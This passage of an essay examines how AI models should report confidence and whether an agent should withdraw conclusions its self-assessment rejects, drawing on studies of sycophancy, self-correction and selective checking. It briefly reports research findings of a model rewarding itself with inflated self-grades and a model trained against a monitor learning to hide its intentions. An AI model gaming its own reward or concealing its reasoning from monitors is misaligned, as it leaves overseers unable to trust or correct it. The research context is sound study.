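Some philosophers think that stakes affect what we may believe as well as what we should do. This view is called pragmatic encroachment, and its defenders include Jason Stanley, Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath. In a standard example from Keith DeRose, a couple want to deposit a paycheck on a Friday but find long lines at the bank. One of them remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. If it hardly matters when they deposit the check, she seems to know that they can come back tomorrow. If an important payment will fail unless the money is in the account by Monday, she seems not to know this, although her evidence is the same.

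A critic can reply that she knows in both cases but ought to check when a mistake would be serious. Even if encroachment is true, it usually concerns knowledge or outright belief, not degrees of confidence. On one version, believing something means being confident enough to rely on it, and the confidence required depends on the stakes. The legal model could then have a confidence of 0.75 that the clause is enforceable under both penalties, but believe it is enforceable when the penalty is 1 and suspend belief when the penalty is 10. This would justify withholding a flat "yes" at high stakes, but not reporting a confidence below 75%.

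Encroachment could affect confidence indirectly. Williamson holds that a person's evidence consists of what she knows. If higher stakes can take away knowledge, they can also take away evidence, and a claim may be less probable on the evidence that remains. If the legal model no longer counts as knowing what a court decided in an earlier case, it might have less support for "yes". But the lost evidence could equally have supported "no", so the argument doesn't show that higher stakes should always lower confidence. The stakes also don't change how often the model's answers at 0.95 have been right.

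If encroachment is right, a model facing a penalty of 10 could say, "My evidence does not justify believing that the clause is enforceable," and remain 75% confident that it is, without being akratic. It would have suspended outright belief, and 0.75 would still be the right level of confidence. It would be akratic if it said this and still believed outright that the clause was enforceable.

### What understatement costs

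Suppose the legal model is 75% confident, which matches its record, but says "40%" to be safe. A user who believes this figure can either act on the answer or do nothing. If a correct answer is worth 1 to the user and the penalty for a mistake is also 1, acting seems to have an expected value of 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20, so the user does nothing. Acting would actually have gained the user 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50 on average. A user with a penalty of 10 would have done nothing even at 75%, so the understatement doesn't protect them any further.

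More generally, saying "40%" instead of "75%" changes decisions only for users whose penalties are between about 0.67 and 3. All of them would have gained on average by acting on the answer. Users with much higher penalties, whom the lower number was meant to protect, make the same decision either way.

The loss can be larger because the question has only two answers. A user who believes there is a 40% chance that the clause is enforceable should believe there is a 60% chance that it isn't. With a penalty of 1, acting on "no" would seem worthwhile, with an expected gain of 0.20. But "no" is right only 25% of the time, so the user would lose 0.50 on average, when acting on "yes" would have gained 0.50.

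GPT-5-nano was a milder example in Wang and colleagues' tests. On grade-school math, its average stated confidence was 0.81, although it was probably right about 97% of the time. Applying the answering rule to its stated confidence slightly lowered its normalized utility across all penalties, from 0.434 to 0.425, because the rule ruled out answers worth giving.

### Users who trust too much

The best argument for understating confidence is that many users don't take stated confidence at face value. Suppose an overtrusting user reads "75%" and acts as if the answer were 95% likely to be right, which multiplies the odds by a little more than six. If the same user reads "40%" instead, they will act as if the probability were about 81%, which is closer to the truth. The table shows the average result for each kind of user, assuming that nobody acts on the opposite answer.

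| User | Model says "75%" | Model says "40%" |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the number literally, penalty of 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Takes the number literally, penalty of 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Overtrusts, penalty of 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Overtrusts, penalty of 10 | −1.75 | 0 |

If each kind of user is split evenly between the two penalties, understatement gives a better average result once more than 22% of users overtrust the model this much. A share that high isn't an absurd assumption, and Jeffrey's division of labor doesn't help users who misread the probability they are given.

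The argument depends on knowing how users distort what they read, though, which varies from person to person, and on users not learning. Users who keep track will notice that answers marked "40%" are right three times out of four, and will start to read "40%" as "75%". The model would then have to give a still lower number to offset a user's overtrust. Other programs may use the number too, and a program that applies the answering threshold doesn't overtrust it, so an understatement has nothing to offset. And if the model wrote "40%" after every answer, it would be back to constant hedging, which doesn't help anyone find the mistakes.

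A developer can try to protect overtrusting users without changing the number by having the model add advice: "About one in four answers like this is wrong. If a mistake would be expensive, have a lawyer check it before you act." If overtrusting users with a penalty of 10 followed this advice, they would avoid the average loss of 1.75, and literal users with a penalty of 1 would keep their gain of 0.50. Understating the number would still have an advantage if overtrusting users ignored the advice but responded to a lower number. A developer could test this by giving some users the advice and others the lower number, then comparing what they did at different stakes.

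## A security agent warned by a reliable reviewer

An AI agent is looking for security flaws in a widely used software library. It traces how one function handles untrusted input and correctly infers that an attacker could run commands the function should block. Before the agent files its report, a reviewer with an excellent record checks the investigation. The reviewer finds no particular error, but warns that investigations like this one are usually defective. The warning is wrong this time, although the agent can't know that. The agent accepts the warning and judges that its conclusion is unjustified, yet it still believes that attackers can exploit the function.

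Agolli uses this case to ask whether an agent should always give up a conclusion that it judges unjustified. A developer could make this a rule, which Agolli calls the veto, to help the agent correct its own mistakes. Agolli argues that the veto could make some agents worse at telling good reasoning from bad, even if their judgments about their reasoning are usually right.

### The case for the veto

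If the agent can't tell good warnings from bad ones, it can only heed them all or ignore them all. The reviewer is usually right, so heeding every warning avoids more mistakes than it causes. A defender of the veto can make this argument without settling whether the agent's belief is still justified.

This defense assumes, as Lasonen-Aarnio does about people, that the agent can't learn to ignore only the misleading warnings. But Agolli thinks an AI agent could have two processes with different information. The process that selects which conclusions to keep might use an internal signal of whether the reasoning was sound, meaning competent given the agent's information, even if that information was misleading. The agent's self-assessment of whether its conclusions are justified might have no access to that signal and no record of how often the kept conclusions came from sound reasoning.

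### A thousand warned conclusions

Suppose an agent reaches 1,000 conclusions and the reviewer warns about all of them. 90% of the warnings are accurate, so 900 conclusions come from defective reasoning and 100 from sound reasoning. Keeping a sound conclusion earns 1 point, keeping a defective one loses 1, and withdrawing either kind scores 0. The internal signal is present in 95% of the sound cases and 5% of the defective ones.

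| Policy | Sound conclusions kept | Defective conclusions kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always withdraw | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always keep | 100 | 900 | −800 |
| Keep when the signal is present | 95 | 45 | +50 |

The defender of the veto is right by a wide margin when there is no signal, since defective conclusions outnumber sound ones by nine to one. But an agent that has the signal does better by keeping some of the conclusions the reviewer warned about. For that to hold, the signal has to be more than nine times as likely in a sound case as in a defective one, and in the example it is 19 times as likely.

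Agolli also gives the self-assessment its own information, such as the result of a fallible check on one step of the reasoning. The self-assessment approves a conclusion if the step passes the check and rejects it otherwise.

| Internal signal | Self-assessment | Sound | Defective | Share sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Approves | 38 | 1 | 97% |
| Present | Rejects | 57 | 44 | 56% |
| Absent | Approves | 2 | 19 | 10% |
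| Absent | Rejects | 3 | 836 | 0.4% |

The agent keeps the 140 conclusions in the first two rows. It is akratic about the 101 in the second row, which it keeps even though its self-assessment rejects them. The self-assessment is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases, because it approves 40 sound conclusions and rejects 880 defective ones. But the veto would change the outcome only for those 101 conclusions. It would remove 57 sound ones along with 44 defective ones, and lower the score from 50 to 37.

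The 101 cases are not a random sample of the self-assessment's judgments. The agent keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present, which is mostly when the reasoning was sound, so a rejection is much more likely to be a mistake in these cases than elsewhere. Similarly, the contract model's mistakes in law were not apparent from its overall record.

The self-assessment is right 920 times mainly because almost all the conclusions are defective. One that rejected everything would be right 900 times, and this one approves only 40 of the 100 sound conclusions. Agolli's point about the 101 cases still holds, but the example doesn't compare the internal signal with a self-assessment that is good at recognizing sound reasoning.

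### Checking instead of withdrawing

The self-assessment is still useful because it helps the agent decide which conclusions to check before reporting them. Suppose an unchecked report earns 1 point if the reasoning was sound and loses 1 point if it was defective. Checking a report subtracts 0.2 points, always reveals whether the reasoning was sound, and stops the report if it was defective.

| Before reporting | 39 approved conclusions | 101 rejected conclusions |
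|---|---|---|
| No check | 37 | 13 |
| Check | 30.2 | 36.8 |

The agent should therefore report the 39 approved conclusions directly and check the other 101, which earns 73.8 points for its reports. Reporting all 140 unchecked would earn 50, and checking them all would earn 67. The agent also earns 50 points for keeping the conclusions, which Agolli counts separately because the agent may use a conclusion in its own work before reporting it.

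Agolli also works out when a developer could safely let the self-assessment alone decide what to keep. Once the self-assessment's information is known, the signal has to add nothing about whether a conclusion is sound. That condition fails in this example. About 6% of the 940 rejected conclusions are sound overall, but the share is 56% when the signal is present and 0.4% when it is absent.

The proof starts from the fact that the 6% is a weighted average of the other two figures. If those figures differ, one must be higher than 6%. For some values of sound conclusions and harms of defective ones, the probability needed to justify keeping a conclusion will lie between 6% and the higher figure. An agent relying only on the self-assessment would then withdraw a conclusion worth keeping. This can't happen if the signal makes no difference to the probability.

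### How much depends on the numbers

Agolli says that the example establishes only a possibility. Small changes to its numbers can reverse the result. If the harm from keeping a defective conclusion is more than about 1.3 times the value of a sound one, the agent should withdraw the 101 disputed conclusions. If the harm is twice the value, following the signal scores only 5 points, and adding the veto raises the score to 36. A false alarm that wastes a programmer's afternoon may do less harm than finding a real flaw does good. A false alarm would do more harm if the agent shut down a hospital's servers whenever it believed it had found a flaw.

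The signal also has to distinguish sound conclusions from defective ones very accurately. If it were present in 85% of sound cases and 15% of defective ones, the agent would keep 85 sound conclusions and 135 defective ones, for a score of −50. Such a signal has an AUROC of 0.85, the same as Orgad and colleagues' probe achieved on the easier task of detecting wrong answers. A graded signal with a stricter cutoff might still do better than withdrawing everything, but the agent would keep fewer sound conclusions.

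The agent could also give up the 101 disputed conclusions until someone had checked them, then restore the 57 sound ones. It would lose only the 13 points it would have earned by using them in the meantime, or nothing if it didn't need them before the check. Agolli accepts that an agent doesn't need to be akratic to get the best score. It could suspend its negative judgment about a conclusion and keep a note to have the conclusion checked.

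Real checks make mistakes too. Suppose a check is wrong equally often on sound and defective conclusions. Checking the 101 disputed conclusions is then better than reporting them unchecked only if the check is wrong less than about 24% of the time. *Sherlock* (2025), a study of systems that check the steps of agents' work, found that more expensive checks weren't always more accurate and that badly applied checks sometimes made the results worse.

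### Is the signal simply more evidence?

A calibrationist can reply that the signal is further evidence about the agent's reliability. When the signal is present and the self-assessment rejects the conclusion, the reasoning is sound 56% of the time, so the agent should be 56% confident that it reasoned well, and no conflict remains. An agent this confident can also agree that it isn't justified in believing its conclusion outright, and Agolli grants that 56% may not be enough for outright belief.

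Independence allows this use of the signal if someone has measured the signal's accuracy in other cases with warnings, just as it allows Anton to use the hospital records.

Agolli accepts much of this reply. If the signal comes from a learned check of the agent's reasoning, there is reason to count it as part of the agent's evidence, and in that case the self-assessment has left out some of the evidence. Giving the self-assessment access to the signal would end the conflict, and the agent would keep the same 140 conclusions. Giving it the record that 95 of those 140 come from sound reasoning would also end the conflict. Using this record isn't bootstrapping, because someone has compared the agent's conclusions with the facts.

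The example is therefore a better argument against the veto than for rational akrasia. A calibrationist can say how confident the agent should be given all its information, but the developer's agent may be unable to use all of that information in its self-assessment. Forcing the agent to follow that self-assessment would then make it less accurate, whether or not its current state is rational.

The reply applies to the contract example. Suppose a reviewer warns about 12 of the 40 answers the model gave with a token confidence of 0.95, and 8 of those 12 are wrong. The other 28 answers then include two mistakes. The model's confidence should be about 0.33 in an answer with a warning and 0.93 in one without. Suppose also that, among the answers with warnings, an internal signal is present in three of the four right ones and one of the eight wrong ones. The model's confidence in an answer with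 both the warning and the signal should then go back up to 0.75.

The reviewer also saves money. If a lawyer's check costs 10 and an uncaught mistake costs 100, checking all 40 answers costs 400. Checking only the 12 that the reviewer warned about costs 120, and the two missed mistakes cost 200, for a total of 320. An answer with both a warning and the signal has a 25% chance of being wrong, so a lawyer should still check it, even though the model should keep it for now.

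### Rewarding agreement

A developer might instead reward the agent whenever its conclusions and its self-assessment agree, without specifying which should change when they conflict. Agolli objects that the agent can easily earn this reward in two ways. It can drop any conclusion its self-assessment rejects, as under the veto, or its self-assessment can come to approve any conclusion it keeps, which Agolli calls the echo.

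Either change may do harm. Agolli contrasts the security agent with an auditing agent that finds two ledger entries with the same identifier and concludes that a company paid an invoice twice. Identifiers in this ledger aren't unique, so the match is no evidence of a double payment. In its self-assessment, the auditing agent correctly rejects the conclusion, but it keeps the conclusion anyway. The veto would correct this agent, while the echo would make its accurate self-assessment inaccurate.

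A developer can't tell from the conflict alone which kind of agent they have. Agolli describes two groups of 1,000 warned conclusions, each containing 100 sound ones. In both groups, the agent keeps 140 conclusions but rejects all 1,000 in its self-assessment. The groups differ only in how many of the kept conclusions are sound.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound conclusions among the 140 kept | 95 | 45 |
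| Score for keeping them | +50 | −50 |
| Score under the veto | 0 | 0 |
| Correct self-assessments | 900 | 900 |
| Correct self-assessments under the echo | 950 | 850 |

The veto hurts the first group and helps the second, while the echo does the opposite. A rule based only on what the agent keeps and what it rejects in its self-assessment must treat both groups alike. Conflict can even become more common as an agent improves. If the auditing agent had first approved its conclusion about the invoice and then learned to spot the error, it would disagree with itself until it also learned to drop the conclusion.

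No study has trained a model for this kind of agreement, but Africa and Ting tested a similar incentive in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025). They trained two small models to do a task and then grade their own answers. When the grade was the reward, Llama 3.1 8B learned to give itself nearly perfect grades for one-sentence summaries, although its accuracy was about 0.05. When the reward was an outside measure of quality, its accuracy was about 0.20. The models also overrated their summaries when their grades didn't affect the reward, but by much less.

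Agolli cites related results from other kinds of training. Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues rewarded a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers, and its performance eventually collapsed. Bowen Baker and colleagues trained a model against a monitor that read its reasoning, and the model learned to hide its intentions.

### Comparative Authority

Agolli proposes replacing the veto with a principle called Comparative Authority. If an agent keeps a conclusion that its self-assessment rejects, that is a reason to examine the conclusion but not automatically to withdraw it. A developer should let the self-assessment force withdrawals only if there is evidence that this makes the agent better at distinguishing sound from defective reasoning among the conclusions it would otherwise keep. Any reliable information that guides the agent's conclusions must also be able to correct the self-assessment,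 but the self-assessment must not merely repeat those conclusions.

Someone should investigate the disputed reasoning directly instead of repeating the method that produced it. The self-assessment should use the internal signal as one input among several and keep its own checks. The agent can also be more careful in what it does than in what it believes. For example, it might keep its conclusion about the library but mark it as contested in the report and postpone any action it couldn't undo.

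This seems a sensible way to run an agent with a known record, but for a new one, the developer should require evidence for keeping conclusions rather than for withdrawing them. If the reviewer is right nine times out of ten and nobody has tested the internal signal, withdrawing conclusions scores 0, while keeping them could score as low as −800.

Good evidence may also be hard to get. Even a developer who graded all 101 disputed conclusions and found 57 sound couldn't be confident that the true share of sound conclusions was above half, because chance alone could easily produce that result.

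### What models do when challenged

Agolli acknowledges that no study has yet measured an internal signal of sound reasoning. Existing probes predict whether an answer is right, but an answer can be right despite bad reasoning, or wrong because good reasoning relied on misleading information. There is also no evidence that a model has such a signal, uses it after a credible warning, and can't use it when assessing itself.

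The closest evidence comes from Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. They asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then told each model that another model, with a stated accuracy, had given the same answer or the opposite one, and let the first model choose again. The other model didn't exist, so they could set its answer and accuracy as they liked.

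Most of the analysis concerns Gemma 3 12B. When the second prompt hid Gemma's first answer and the adviser disagreed, Gemma usually switched if its token confidence, after temperature scaling, was below a threshold. A calibrated model should switch only if the adviser is more likely than the model to be right.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Gemma usually switched below | It should have switched below |
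|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| 70% | 0.96 | 0.70 |

So an internal measure of confidence helps predict whether a model keeps an answer, as Agolli's argument requires. But Gemma gave far too much weight to disagreement. Its confidence changed on average 2.58 times as much as it should have when the adviser disagreed, but only 1.1 times as much when the adviser agreed. When an adviser who was more than 70% accurate disagreed, Gemma switched its answer nearly every time. A security agent that responded this way to a reviewer who was right 90% of the time would have dropped its conclusion, so it would not have been akratic.

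Gemma switched answers after 39% of disagreements when it could see its first answer, compared with 85% when the answer was hidden. Seeing the answer raised its confidence by about 0.21, even though this gave it no new information. The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to another model. A model may therefore keep an answer partly because the answer is its own, which has nothing to do with sound reasoning. An agent that kept its conclusions for this reason would be like the auditing agent, and the veto might improve it.

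Two studies looked inside models for a pattern that makes them give in to pushback. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found no usable pattern in two very small models. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) found one in a larger model, Qwen 7B, and removing it made the model change its answers about 27% less often. This is some evidence that an internal signal affects whether a model keeps an answer. But a model's tendency to give in doesn't measure how soundly it reasons, and removing that tendency could make it keep bad answers as well as good ones.

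Pushback did more harm than good in the two very small models. They replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in about 42% of challenges, while the same challenges corrected only about 13% of their wrong answers. Larger models are steadier. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) challenged nine reasoning models' correct answers over eight rounds. All but Claude 4.5 kept their answers more consistently than GPT-4o, an older model that doesn't reason before answering. Average accuracy during the challenges was 99% for GPT-5.1, 91% for GPT-4o and 86% for Claude 4.5.

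Suggesting a particular wrong answer was among the most effective challenges for every model. A user's claim to be an expert was the least effective for most models, and it is the closest of the eight challenges to the reviewer's warning. But that user offered no track record, and a model that ignores such a claim might still heed a reviewer with an excellent record. Since Li and colleagues challenged only correct answers, their results don't show whether the steadier models would also have kept wrong answers.

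Even models that usually keep their answers under pressure can eventually abandon them. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), the question "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of models' answers, and false claims from users reversed 13% to 27.5% of correct judgments. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) found a line of argument that made each model it tested abandon a basic commitment, although newer models resisted social pressure better than older ones.

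### What models do when they review their own work

Agolli cites a 2024 paper by Jie Huang and colleagues, who found that models reviewing their own answers without outside help changed right answers to wrong ones more often than they corrected wrong ones. That is no longer true in general. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on several kinds of task and found that self-review usually helped, especially when answers were easy to check. The table compares logic problems, where a solution is hard to find but easy to verify, with multiple-choice reasoning questions. The figures are shares of all answers.

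| Model | Logic: corrected | Logic: spoiled | Reasoning: corrected | Reasoning: spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.5% | 2.1% | 8.5% | 9.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9% | 0% | 12.8% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5% | 0.4% | 7.0% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.0% | 0% | 4.0% | 2.9% |

A model that always acts on its own criticism can do only as well as that criticism allows. In a word game where players give one-word clues, Claude Haiku did worse after reviewing its own clues. It replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, so it hardly distinguished good clues from bad ones in its reviews.

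Agents that write software are poor judges of their own work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three leading models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks, then asked each model how likely the finished code was to be right. GPT-5.2 Codex estimated 73% on average but succeeded on 35% of the tasks, and Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% but succeeded on 22%. The estimates were barely better than chance at separating good code from bad, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.58. GPT and Claude Opus 4.5 usually became less confident as they watched the work progress, but their confidence fell about as much when the work was going to succeed as when it was going to fail. A veto based on such doubts would reject good and bad work almost indiscriminately.

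Telling the reviewing model to look for bugs improved its estimates but raised the cost per task from $0.23 to $0.52. Claude's AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64. For GPT, the instruction lowered confidence about equally on good and bad code, and Platt scaling of its ordinary estimates gave much better calibration than the search for bugs did. With only 100 tasks, the differences in AUROC could be due to chance. Even Claude's 0.64 would be too low for Agolli's example, where the check is worth its price only if it is wrong less than about 24% of the time. A yes-or-no check with an AUROC of 0.64 would be wrong 36% of the time if it were equally fallible on good and bad work.

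### Checking only when in doubt

The agent in Agolli's example has to choose between reporting a conclusion, checking it and withholding it. When a check carries a penalty of 0.2 and is always accurate, the agent should report a conclusion that is more than 80% likely to be sound, withhold one that is less than 20% likely, and check anything in between. It should therefore check the 101 disputed conclusions, which are 56% likely to be sound.

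Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) prove in *When to Trust the Cheap Check* that a policy of this form is best whenever a system has a cheap, calibrated score and an expensive, reliable check. The policy saves money only if the score also distinguishes well between correct and incorrect outputs. They tested it on small Sudoku puzzles, with a model proposing one digit at a time. Checking every step solved 44.2% of the puzzles and took 5.32 expensive checks per puzzle. Checking selectively solved 43.1% with 2.87 checks, while relying on the cheap score alone solved 33.6%.

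Their system also checks a few of the steps that it would normally accept or reject outright, because it would never detect its confident mistakes if it didn't. An agent that checked only the conclusions its self-assessment rejected would likewise never detect errors among the ones it approved.

Selective checking also helps agents that carry out long tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026) had an agent state its confidence before each step and explain its doubts. When its confidence was below a threshold, the agent used that explanation to generate several alternatives and chose one. This raised the success rate on simulated household tasks from 63.6% to 74.3%, compared with 66.4% when the agent reviewed every step. Selective checking accounts for only part of that difference, because the agent also compared several alternatives and kept a record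 of its earlier doubts.

In 14.3% of all episodes, the new method succeeded where the original agent had failed and a repair was needed. In another 3.6%, it failed where the original agent had succeeded. Reflection sometimes made the agent very confident in a bad plan. Its confidence often rose more in failed episodes than in successful ones, so an agent may stop doubting a plan after self-review without having resolved the doubt.

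*SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) used a separate small model to decide when a coding agent needed help. It scored each action the agent proposed. If the score was low, the agent proposed alternatives and the small model chose among them. The table shows results for an agent based on MiniMax-M2.7 on 500 programming tasks.

| Checking | Steps checked | Tasks solved | Relative cost |
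|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Every step, by the agent's own model | 100% | 75.3% | 3.35 |
| Every step, by an untrained small model | 100% | 76.4% | 2.26 |
| Selected steps, by the trained small model | 3.4% | 77.2% | 1.09 |

The gain of 1.7 percentage points is only slightly larger than the variation between runs, and the cost figures exclude the cost of running the small model. But a second agent, based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, improved by about the same amount at 1.13 times the original cost. Having the agent's own model check every step more than tripled the cost without solving more tasks.

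Low confidence can also help people decide which attempts to review. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), the 20% of agents' attempts with the lowest estimated confidence contained half of all the errors. A person who reviewed only those attempts could catch up to half the errors but would miss those in the attempts with higher estimated confidence.

The security agent could settle its doubt more easily by writing an attack and running it on an isolated copy of the library. If the attack worked, the agent would have good evidence of the flaw without relying on the reasoning the reviewer had criticized. If the attack failed, the agent would have less reason to believe the flaw existed but couldn't rule it out, because the attack itself might contain a mistake.
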